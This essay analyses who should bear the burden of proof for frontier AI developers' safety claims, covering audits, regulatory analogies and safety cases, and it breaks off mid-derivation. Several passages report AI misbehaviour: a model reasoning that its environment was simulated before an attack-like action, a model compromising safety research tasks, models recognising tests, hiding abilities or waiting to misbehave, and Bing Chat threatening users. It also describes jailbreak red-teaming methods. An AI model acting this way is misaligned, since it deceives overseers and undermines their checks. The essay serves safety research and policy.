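# The burden of proof for AI developers' safety claims, and the incentive to race

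## What do AI developers claim about safety, and why can outsiders not simply check?

Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, that train AI models at or near the current limit of capability. Their models write software and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, and the same abilities could help someone break into a network or make a weapon. The developers therefore publish safety claims, which are statements that a model, a safeguard or a company practice keeps some risk acceptably low. For example, a developer may claim that a model lacks some dangerous skill, that a filter stops misuse, or that staff followed the company's own rules. The developer that makes a claim usually also holds most of the evidence for it.

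The burden of proof is the duty to supply evidence for a claim, and whoever carries it loses if the evidence falls short. Courts have rules that assign this duty, but people still dispute who carries it for AI safety claims and how strong the evidence has to be. Competition intensifies the dispute because careful testing takes time, and the companies that ask for trust are also racing one another.

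### Four kinds of claim

Some claims are about what a model can do or tends to do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September, makes two typical claims of this kind, based on thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons. CB-2 covers models that could replace the few world-leading specialists a team would need to develop a new one. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as past CB-1 and short of CB-2. Part of its evidence comes from experts who planned attacks with the model's help and scored that help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median score was 2. Two chemistry experts rated the model on a par with a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Anthropic says it holds its judgement with some uncertainty, which is warranted when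 the ratings differ this much.

Claims about a model's tendencies are also hard to check. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison used a simulation built on more than 54,000 internal OpenAI coding tasks, and outsiders cannot easily rerun it.

Other claims concern safeguards. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Fable has extra filters and is available to the public, while Mythos is available only to vetted users. Anthropic's statement that it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable therefore matters a great deal. A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model past its safeguards, and how much the statement shows depends on how thorough the search for one was.

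Developers sometimes have the relevant evidence but do not release it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cybersecurity incidents involving its models in evaluation environments. In one, Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a software package would be an attack if its environment were real, then reasoned its way to the conclusion that the environment was simulated. Anthropic told Congress that the safeguards on its commercial products would have prevented the behaviour. Congressman Greg Casar, who had asked for the logs in August (Casar, 2026), replied that nobody outside the company could evaluate this claim while Anthropic withheld them.

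Some claims about company practice are too vague to check, although they concern what people did and so look easier to verify. Anthropic writes in *Voluntary commitments* that before each release "we conduct thorough testing to identify potential risks", and it is hard to think of an observation that would count against this. OpenAI made a more specific claim in February 2026, when it said it had followed its own safety framework in releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, disputed the claim, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026).

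OpenAI had put the model in its "high" category for cybersecurity. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring extra protection against deception and sabotage by any model in that category. OpenAI answered that the protection was required only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods, and it called its own wording ambiguous. It said the model lacked such autonomy, but it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts. On OpenAI's reading, whether it had followed the framework it had written depended on whether the model had this capability, which OpenAI judged with its own tests.

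OpenAI also handled two similar doubts in opposite ways. In its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the company admits that it had no definitive evidence of high cyber capability either, but it assumed the worse case and switched on the associated safeguards. On autonomy, it accepted the reassuring reading of its proxies. Neither choice is absurd, but no one outside OpenAI had a say in either.

The remaining claims are about how fast a company is moving and what it intends to hold back. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", a noticeable improvement on many internal tasks, which it used heavily inside the company and had no current plans to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), OpenAI was meanwhile slowing the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI released Astra twenty days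 after that story, with stronger protections and a "Critical" cyber rating. Outsiders can see when Astra was released but not when OpenAI would otherwise have released it, so they cannot check how much the company slowed down. The same problem applies to Anthropic's statement, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

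### The documents that carry the claims

The first company published a safety framework in September 2023, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Nine of the twelve frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, eight give conditions for halting development, and all twelve provide for later changes.

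Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, CB-2, used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the people Anthropic had in mind. It now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic says its models may give significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Its conclusion that Mythos 5.1 falls below CB-2 therefore depends partly on where Anthropic set the threshold. There may be good reasons for the change, but a reader who sees only the conclusion would not know about it.

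A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. A risk report periodically assesses the risks from all of a developer's models, including unreleased ones. Anthropic (2025) piloted this kind of report on a single model, Claude Opus 4, with an outside review by METR.

The pilot also resembles a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. A system card can list results without explaining how they fit together, but the writer of a safety case has to state the conclusion and show how the evidence supports it, so critics can see which step to challenge.

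### Why reading is not checking

These documents contain a lot of information, some of it unflattering, but the developer picks the tests. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in the September system card in-house. When a model scores too high for the tests to be informative, staff judgement replaces them. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. The model had by then scored near the top of most of the relevant tests, so they could no longer settle the question. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the conclusion rested primarily on an internal survey of 16 staff members. They may well have been right, but readers of the published report could not question them.

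Developers also change their tests after publishing results. Nineteen days after releasing Astra, OpenAI (2026) added a note to the system card saying it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the change, but some of the alignment figures people read at launch came from tests it later revised.

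*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by researchers at the Norwegian research centre Simula, reports that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in Anthropic's card for these earlier models. Some results depend on Anthropic's internal testing software or on very large computing budgets, and others on configurations that the public cannot use. The analysis also highlights a finding by the UK government's AI safety institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic published this figure, but under a headline that the researchers considered reassuring. They found similar limits in cards from OpenAI and Google. Reading a card can reveal a gap between headline and detail but cannot show whether the detail is right, and the Simula team did not test the models.

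Outsiders also lack access to some of the models that developers test. They cannot use Model 2 at all, and even when a model is released, its developer has often tested versions that it never releases. Anthropic ran much of its biological testing of Mythos 5.1 on an earlier snapshot that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, because refusals would have hidden what the model could do. This method is sound, but it means that the public gets a different model from the one that produced the scores.

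Developers also withhold information. In its risk report on the model Mythos Preview, Anthropic gives two reasons for deleting text: publication might help people misuse the model, or it might reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. Both reasons are legitimate, but either could also be used to hide something embarrassing. For the August 2026 report, Anthropic asked an instance of Mythos 5 to compare the draft with internal records. The Next Web reported that Anthropic then published the model's criticism that the company had entirely deleted an incident that was among the most informative about model alignment, when it could have described it in abstract terms. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought better of Anthropic after working through the same document, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it", which readers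 cannot check.

Finally, some of the risk arises before a model is released, when no customer or outside researcher would come across it. Developers use their newest models to write code and generate training data, and often give them wide access to internal systems. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered the dangers from AI agents (models that take actions by themselves, such as running programs) used inside these companies.

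The contractor case in The Next Web's report shows how extensive such a problem can be. Anthropic uses automatic filters called classifiers to block answers that would help someone make a biological weapon. Between May 2025 and April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms outside contractors use to talk to its models and rate them. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging. When Anthropic later searched the transcripts, it found no clearly concerning misuse. But in February 2026, while the filters were still off on those platforms, it had published a rating of "very low" for the risk from its models without considering the platforms. It has since corrected the rating to "low".

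Anthropic did not know this in February, and nothing in this account suggests that it lied. Outsiders depend on both a developer's honesty and its knowledge of its own systems, and they cannot check either from a published report.

### Testing, verifying and auditing

People use "evaluation" and "audit" loosely for several activities that support very different conclusions. Testing a model means giving it questions or tasks and recording what it does. Outsiders can test any public model, and sometimes an unreleased one by agreement. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, had four business days with Astra before its release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The results describe the version tested, under the conditions of the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of human control over AI,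 told NPR that it is hard to generalise much from results beyond the specific settings of the test. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

Verifying a claim means checking whether the evidence supports a particular statement. This can require the logs, the test instructions and the exact version of the model, and it only works if the statement is specific enough to be wrong. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) made an early and influential argument for this kind of checking. Its authors came from OpenAI, Google and many universities and institutes, and they wrote at a time when many technology companies were adopting ethics principles. They argued that outsiders could rarely tell whether a company's actions matched its principles, and that developers should instead make verifiable claims, which they defined as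 falsifiable statements whose likelihood can be judged using evidence and arguments. They compared aviation, where passengers rely on the norms, laws and institutions around aircraft safety and largely ignore a manufacturer's publicity. Their recommendations included work on how to conduct and fund third-party auditing, as an alternative to companies assessing themselves. They conceded that some important claims cannot be verified, and that verification alone would not make development responsible.

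Auditing a company is broader still. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define it as a process in which a third party with deep access to non-public information rigorously verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. They want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including how it uses models internally and how it makes safety decisions, because a model that never reaches a customer can still cause harm. At the highest of their four levels of assurance, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but they say this is not yet feasible.

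Anthropic's missing filters illustrate the difference. Someone who tested the public product would probably have found the filters working. Verifying that they ran on all traffic would have required internal records, and on the contractor platforms the logging was off too. An auditor would first have had to ask which routes led to the models, and might still have missed the contractor platforms. Some developers now plan to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, which could make such questions easier to ask. In September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, voluntarily pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, NPR reported. That wording leaves open how much scrutiny the companies would accept.

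Outsiders know less than the developer, and publishing more cannot fully remove this information asymmetry because some secrets are legitimate. The developer also gains from being believed, since customers buy more readily, investors worry less and governments have less cause to intervene. People can mostly trust a better-informed party that has nothing to gain, such as a weather service, and they can deal with a seller who stands to gain when they can inspect the goods. A frontier developer is better informed and also stands to gain. This hurts honest developers too, because their true claims look to outsiders much like a rival's false ones.

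## Who should bear the burden of proof, and how strong must the proof be?

The phrase "burden of proof" covers several questions, and people who agree on one may disagree on the others. One question is who must produce evidence, a duty lawyers call the burden of production. Another is who must persuade, and so loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. This is the burden of persuasion. As Hay and Spier explain in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, a court does not search for the facts itself, so a party that carries the burden and brings no evidence loses.

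Regulators also have to set a default for whether a developer may release a model while doubt remains. A court ends the doubt with a verdict, but a government can leave a question about a model open for months. OpenAI set defaults of this kind when it made opposite choices about the cyber skills and the autonomy of GPT-5.3-Codex.

Someone could believe that developers should publish all their test results, but that a regulator should have to prove a model is dangerous before blocking it, and that the developer may sell the model in the meantime. It would be confusing to describe this person as simply for or against putting the burden of proof on developers.

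Where the burden of proof falls affects whether developers have a reason to share data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares an audit to a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts from a presumption, called the null hypothesis, and rejects it only if the evidence is strong enough. If the auditor presumes that a system complies with the rules, its developer has no incentive to hand over data, because data can only help the auditor reject that presumption. If the auditor presumes that it doesn't comply, the developer wants to supply enough evidence to change the auditor's mind, though it would probably still share only the favourable evidence.

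Cen and Alur also point out that a statistically significant result can reject a presumption but cannot confirm one. An auditor who presumes safety and finds no danger has therefore not shown that the system is safe. Anthropic's statement that it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable has the same limitation.

But reversing the presumption does not always work. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) models a regulator who sees only how a system behaves on a limited sample of tests. A developer pays a fee to enter the market, and the test results determine how much its licence lets it earn. The regulator wants to set these amounts so that developers with compliant systems expect a profit, while the others expect none and stay out. The paper's main theorem is that this is possible only if every random mixture of non-compliant systems is also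 non-compliant.

Ordinary checklists often break that condition. Suppose a rule requires an average score above 60 on each of two tests. One model scores 100 and 40, another scores 40 and 100, and both fail. A service that sends each query to one of them at random will average 70 on both tests and pass, although neither model has improved. The regulator can close this loophole only by turning away some compliant developers. The theoretical model also assumes that developers know how their own systems behave. A company that is honestly mistaken, as Anthropic was about the missing filters on its contractor platforms, would enter the market anyway.

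### The case for putting the burden on developers

In April 2023 the policy researcher Akash Wasil objected to the habit among people who test language models of treating a model as safe if they found no evidence of danger. Some held that companies should be free to deploy any model in which ARC Evals, the small team that later became METR, could find nothing wrong. In *Shifting the burden of proof*, Wasil proposed that developers be required to supply evidence that a model is safe, and that a government body, or one the government approves, review that evidence.

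Wasil argued that a catastrophe could be permanent, whereas caution would delay the benefits of safe AI by some years. Wasil also argued that tests might miss dangerous abilities, particularly if a model had reasons to hide them, and that it made little sense to rely on outside auditors to prove danger because they would have less money, expertise and access than the companies they examined. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adds that developers get their information earlier, and that some of it is tacit knowledge they could not easily pass on.

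The argument from the stakes needs some estimate of how likely the catastrophe is, and Wasil did not offer one. The worry about tests looks stronger now than in 2023, since models do sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Another argument for placing the burden on developers is that they create the risk and collect the revenue, while much of the possible harm would fall on people who never agreed to it.

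The imbalance of information supports Wasil less when outsiders have more access to the evidence. The US Supreme Court considered a comparable argument in *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), which Wrightslaw reprints. The parents of a child with learning disabilities disputed his school district's plan for him and argued that the district should bear the burden of proof because it held the relevant facts. The Court disagreed, partly because the law already gave parents a realistic chance to see the evidence and to have an expert who could match the district's. By the same reasoning, this argument for shifting the burden to AI developers is strong while outsiders see little, but it would weaken if evaluators could see what the developers' staff see.

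Wasil and several co-authors developed the proposal in *Affirmative safety* (2024). They want regulators to name categories of risk and set an acceptable level for each, and developers to show that they stay below it. A lack of clear evidence of danger would not be enough. As illustrations, they suggest limits of 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and for a widespread loss of control over AI, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. They do not say whether the limits apply per model, per company or per year, which would make a large difference. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly proposes that states decide how much risk is tolerable and developers demonstrate that they are within it.

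### Would a demand for proof amount to a ban?

In a comment on Wasil's post *Reframing the burden of proof*, one reader argued that nobody knows how to prove a model is safe, so a rule that demands proof beyond a reasonable doubt is in effect a ban on AI development. The reader expected a government unwilling to enforce a ban to settle for a substitute. It might accept six thousand pages of paperwork that only large companies could produce, or proof of a narrow claim, such as that a model never uses a racial slur.

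Wasil answered that strict regulation is not the same as a ban. That is true, but the distinction helps little if nobody can meet the standard. Wasil admits in the post that researchers could not say concretely what evidence would suffice, and *Affirmative safety* acknowledges that frontier systems had few formal safety guarantees in 2024.

I think the critic is right about certainty and wrong about the burden. 

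No developer can meet a standard of certainty, but a developer could carry the burden of persuasion under a modest standard and still release many models. People who want a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the most capable systems should accept that nobody may be able to meet it for years, and defend the resulting halt on its merits.

Another commenter agreed with Wasil but preferred the term "burden of evidence", because in practice a developer would report that it had spent a certain amount of effort attacking its own model and had found no problems. This term more accurately describes what anyone can currently supply. It also weakens the demand, perhaps unintentionally, because such a report meets the burden of production even if it persuades nobody.

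A commenter quoted the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger's concern that checking a finished model for deception may be harder than training one that does not deceive, because the checker is up against a capable adversary. If regulators focused on one kind of test, developers would work to pass it and might neglect better methods. Wasil replied that regulators should be flexible and accept arguments about how a developer trained the model. That seems right, though flexible rules also give developers more room to choose the evidence that suits them.

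### Improving as they go, or waiting for evidence of harm

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, doubts that anyone can meet a rigorous standard soon. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), he argues that mature risk management could take decades, and that neither stopping AI development for that long nor leaving it unregulated is appealing. He would rather have companies develop safety policies the way they develop products, by releasing an early version, noticing what goes wrong and revising it. His main example is the if-then commitment, a company's promise to add certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability.

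Karnofsky accepts that early versions of companies' policies will be vague and poorly justified. He suggests that critics look less at rigour and more at how often a company revises its policy and whether it resolves the open questions it has listed. Governments find it harder to revise their rules, so he proposes laws that require some general features, such as third-party audits, and leave the details to companies. He also suggests safety institutes that can publish findings but have little power to enforce them.

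Under this approach, developers produce evidence but don't have to persuade anyone before a release. Much then depends on whether revisions tighten or loosen the limits. Anthropic's looser threshold for novel weapons might be a sensible correction, or the company might have relaxed the limit as it came close to reaching it. Counting revisions would not distinguish the two. Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He has since joined Anthropic, and 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* includes his view that a company can prototype policies that regulators could later mandate.

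Others put the burden on whoever wants a restriction. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects examples from the debate over a 2024 California safety bill and the period around it. Representative Zoe Lofgren and colleagues wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, opposed departing from existing rules until people understood the marginal risk, meaning the risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. The computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors asked for a high standard of evidence before "highly committal" policies.

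Requiring proof of safety in advance raises a reasonable concern. Regulators usually wrote the rules for older technologies after those technologies had caused harm, and a government that had demanded proof of safety from every inventor would have blocked many useful inventions.

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is skewed because companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it. Casper and colleagues add that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, and quote a doctor who in 1965 urged Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". This history is a reason to be suspicious of similar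 calls about AI, but it does not show that the people making them are wrong.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Bommasani and colleagues asked for strong evidence before highly committal policies, which leaves room for requiring disclosure now, and Casper and colleagues mostly want rules that help people find and study risks. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, criticize rules that apply to particular models, but they also want regulation to help the public and government understand risks before clearly dangerous properties emerge. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts simulations, adversarial testing and historical experience as evidence, as well as observed harm. These positions all support placing a burden of production on developers, whatever one thinks about the burden of persuasion.

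The burden of persuasion can also be split. Those who want regulation would first have to show that a class of systems could plausibly cause grave harm, and each developer would then have to show that its own system is safe enough. Lofgren's objection had some force against the first step in 2024, but it has less now that OpenAI has given Astra a "Critical" cyber rating and Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help people with basic training make known weapons. Nobody has recorded mass casualties from such systems, and these are judgements about capability, but the developers made them about their own products.

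### Setting the standard by the costs of error

How strong the evidence should be depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* sets out this approach for trials. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 90%. If the two possible mistakes are equally bad, as they may be in a civil case, a probability above 50% is enough.

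The same reasoning works for releasing a model. Let H be the cost of releasing a model that turns out to cause the harm, D the cost of holding back a model that would have been harmless, and p the chance of harm given the evidence. Releasing has an expected cost of p × H. Holding back has an expected cost of (1 − p) × D. Release is the better choice when p × H is less than (1 − p) × D, which rearranges to:

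p < D / (D + H)

If H is a thousand times D, the limit is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The developer would have to make its audience about 99.9% sure that the model will not cause the harm, which is stricter than the 95% that some scholars suggest for criminal trials.

Suppose two officials read the same evidence and both put the chance of harm at 0.2%. One thinks H is 100 times D, which gives a limit of about 1%, and would allow the release. The other thinks H is 1,000 times D, which gives a limit of about 0.1%, and would not. They disagree only about how bad a catastrophe or a delay would be. Much of the dispute over the burden of proof seems to be of this kind. Someone who has human extinction in mind will make H enormous, while someone who thinks of delayed medicines, or of defenders going without good tools, will raise D. *Affirmative safety* gives an example limit of 1 in 100,000, which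 is right by this formula only if the harm is about 100,000 times as bad as a mistaken delay.

A developer's own costs also differ from society's. Suppose the harm (H) is 1,000 times the cost of delay (D), but the company would go bankrupt after paying for a tenth of the harm. If it bears the whole cost of delay, it would accept a risk of up to about 1%, ten times the limit society should set. In practice, customers bear some of the cost of delay, which lowers the risk the developer would accept. The two errors would cancel out only by luck, so there is a case for having someone other than the developer set the standard.

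Wasil's critics also worried that strict rules might hold back a responsible developer and let a careless one get ahead. To include this in the formula, suppose that holding back leads a rival to release a model with a chance r of causing the same harm. The expected loss from holding back then grows by r × H, and the limit becomes (D + r × H) / (D + H). If H is 1,000 times D and r is 1%, the limit rises from about 0.1% to about 1.1%. The objection can therefore matter a great deal, but it assumes that the rival would release only if the first company held back. Every developer can make this claim about its rivals, and a rule that binds them all removes much of the problem, at least within one country.

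The formula leaves out some options, such as releasing a model only to a few vetted users, as Anthropic does with Mythos. If that cuts H to 50 times D, the limit rises to about 2%. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) says assessors should consider how severe an error would be, whether it is reversible, and what alternatives exist. Repeated releases also increase the overall risk. If each of a hundred releases carries an independent 0.1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 9.5%.

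The largest difficulty is estimating p. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton researchers whom Casper and colleagues quote, regard estimates of the risk from human-level AI as meaningless because there is no past data to calibrate them. They have a point about precision, but a government still has to pick a default, and either choice is a bet on which side of the limit p lies. Some legal scholars discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also argue that a high probability is not enough, and that the evidence should include everything a conscientious investigation would turn up. This matters when the developer chooses the evidence, because an estimate of 0.1% from incomplete tests deserves less weight than the same estimate from thorough ones.

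### How other industries assign the burden

Wasil's model was the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose history shows how much the default matters. After a toxic medicine killed more than a hundred Americans in 1937, Congress required companies to send the agency evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If the agency did not object within a set period, the company could start selling. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking for more data, while in other countries it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The 1962 amendments barred companies from selling a new drug until the agency approved it, and required them to show through well-controlled studies that the drug works.

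A drug is a fixed substance with a stated use, and researchers test it on a limited number of volunteers, counting outcomes they defined beforehand. A general-purpose model has no single use, its developer keeps changing it, and people who misuse it may harm others outside any trial. Approval before sale would also come too late for risks from models a company already uses internally. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that approval regulation for frontier AI deserves serious consideration, but recommends taking several preparatory steps first.

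Commenters on Wasil's post added that people criticise the FDA both for being too slow, such as when it approved a Covid vaccine later than Britain did, and for being too lenient, such as when it approved a doubtful Alzheimer's drug. One of them thought AI regulators would face both criticisms, whereas few people object that aircraft are too safe.

Nuclear regulators work with clearer targets. An applicant for a US reactor licence carries the burden of proof, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must find "reasonable assurance" that the plant will not endanger the public. *Affirmative safety* cites a design target for damage to the reactor core of less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers can estimate this frequency because they know the main ways a core can fail and have failure rates for many of the parts. Karnofsky points out that AI has a much broader and vaguer set of risks, with no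 comparable record. Critics of nuclear licensing complain that regulators answer for accidents but not for the pollution from coal plants that run in a reactor's place, which amounts to setting D too low.

Aircraft makers have to show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable, in practice about one in a billion flight hours. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets authorised employees of the manufacturer do much of the checking on its behalf. This system failed with Boeing's 737 MAX, which had software that could push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing classified a failure of this software as less than catastrophic, so the design could rely on a single sensor. Boeing later made the software more powerful, and in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department it admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the change. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software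 on two flights, in 2018 and 2019, and 346 people died.

Boeing carried the burden of proof throughout, but its own staff did much of the judging, and the FAA did not know what had changed. Frontier developers similarly classify their own models, and the classification determines which safeguards the models need. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) draws another lesson from aviation, that whoever deploys a system should have to keep showing that its approval still holds. In AI practice, by contrast, a deployment is presumed valid until something goes wrong. The comparison with aircraft has limits. Engineers understand flight far better than they understand large models. Authorities could also ground every 737 MAX, whereas a developer can cut off access to a model it hosts but cannot recall stolen weights.

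By contrast, a company in the United States can sell most ordinary products, such as toasters, without anyone's approval. If a toaster catches fire, regulators may order a recall and the owner may sue, but the owner must then show that the toaster was defective and caused the damage. Makers of cribs and other children's products, however, must have them tested before sale. Allowing companies to sell without approval works well when each failure is small, people can trace it to the product, and the maker can afford to pay for the damage. Many harms from chatbots, such as bad advice about a tax return, roughly meet these conditions. An engineered pandemic would be large and hard to trace to a model, and no developer could pay for the damage.

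## What would count as evidence that a model is safe?

In several older industries, a developer that carries the burden of proof has to present a safety case, an argument that the risk is acceptably low. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI*, the idea spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics of the earlier approach pointed out that a company could follow every design rule without asking whether its plant was safe.

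A safety case has four parts. The objective is the claim to establish, such as a limit on some risk. The argument breaks that claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough to check, and the evidence supports these narrower claims. The scope states the setting in which the argument holds, including who can use the system and with what safeguards. Readers are supposed to presume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise, so the burden of persuasion falls on the developer.

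### A small safety case

Suppose a developer wants to show that its new model gives no serious help with attacks on the software that runs power and water systems. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how to argue for such claims, and this example is a simplified version of the one in that paper.

The claim is too vague to test as it stands. "Serious help" could mean raising a technically minded person with no hacking experience to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer might limit the claim to the next six months, during which customers could use the model only through the developer's servers and could not retrain it. If the developer planned to publish the weights, it would need a stronger case because it could not take them back.

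The top claim is then that, in this setting, the model does not raise a non-expert to apprentice level at finding and exploiting flaws in such software. The developer could support it with five narrower claims:

1. The developer has identified the easiest ways to carry out such an attack. The evidence would be records of past attacks and advice from government specialists.
2. The test tasks are a fair stand-in for the real work. The evidence would be trials in which apprentices do much better on the tasks than non-experts do.
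3. Non-experts using the model score below apprentice level, and so does the model working by itself. The evidence would be test results and an outsider's check of them.
4. The testers got the best performance they could out of the model. The evidence would be logs of the prompts, software tools and extra training they tried.
5. Nothing will change this during the six months. The evidence would be monitoring for new kinds of attack, and a workable plan for taking the model offline.

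A table of test scores supports only the claim about scores. It is weak evidence for a claim about power stations unless the tasks are representative and the testers tried hard. Goemans and colleagues also want developers to write down "defeaters", the ways a step in the argument could fail. For example, governments keep some methods of attack secret, so the developer's list of them may be incomplete. Commercial pressure may lead testers to pick tasks the model does badly on. A plan to take the model offline may also provide little assurance, since a company has strong reasons not to withdraw a product.

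Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, but suggest that later work could attach probabilities, which would be worth doing. If the five claims are independent and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If one is false, the model may still be harmless, but the argument no longer shows that it is. For all five to be true with 99.9% probability, each would have to be about 99.98% likely.

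### Three ways to argue

The example above is an inability argument, meaning an argument that the model cannot do the harmful thing even without safeguards. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) expected developers to rely on such arguments first and to need others as models improved, and this has happened. OpenAI gave Astra a "Critical" cyber rating, so it can hardly argue that the model cannot help attackers. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic still makes an inability argument about novel weapons, but for known ones it has to rely on filters and on vetting users.

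An argument from safeguards needs evidence about how much effort it takes to get past them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could measure this. Experts write a set of requests that an attacker would need answered. A red team, a group rewarded for breaking the safeguards, tries to get the answers, and the developer records how many requests each member gets answered in a given time. The developer then adds the time an attacker would lose to account bans.

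Suppose a model's answers would save a novice 200 hours of work. If getting them past the safeguards takes 300 hours, the model is no help, and if it takes 20 hours, the safeguards barely matter. For less obvious cases, Clymer and colleagues propose estimating how long novices would keep trying and how likely they would be to succeed after that much effort. The developer makes this estimate first without the model and then with the model and its safeguards, and the difference is the risk the model adds.

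This kind of evidence goes out of date quickly. A universal jailbreak is a method for getting the model to answer any request, and once someone posts one online, other attackers can get past the safeguards almost immediately. The red team therefore has to keep working after release, and the developer has to act before the risk forecast for the coming month exceeds the limit. The one-month period is arbitrary and represents the time the developer needs to react.

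Google DeepMind takes a similar approach in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). It gives its red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because real attackers may put in much more effort than the red team does. It acknowledges that although red teams can measure how hard a dangerous ability is to reach, relating this to the overall risk needs more research. Estimates of how many people would try to reach such an ability, and how hard they would try, come largely from expert judgement, and I expect most of the disagreement to be about these estimates.

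The most ambitious argument is that the model could cause harm but can be trusted to behave as its developer intends. The developer needs evidence that the model behaves well in a wide range of situations, and a reason to think it will continue to do so in use. Clymer and colleagues pointed out that an input too rare to come up in testing may still come up among millions of users. A model might also behave well only while waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave, and they thought that ruling this out would probably take fundamental advances in research. A developer that cannot show that its model can be trusted can argue instead that monitoring and restrictions would stop the model if it tried to cause harm.

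They also expect developers to rely on AI systems for advice about whether other AI systems are safe, but someone must first show that the advising systems are themselves trustworthy.

### What a clean test record can show

Suppose a tester runs n independent tests and the model fails none of them. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible, with 95% confidence, we set this chance to 5%:

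(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

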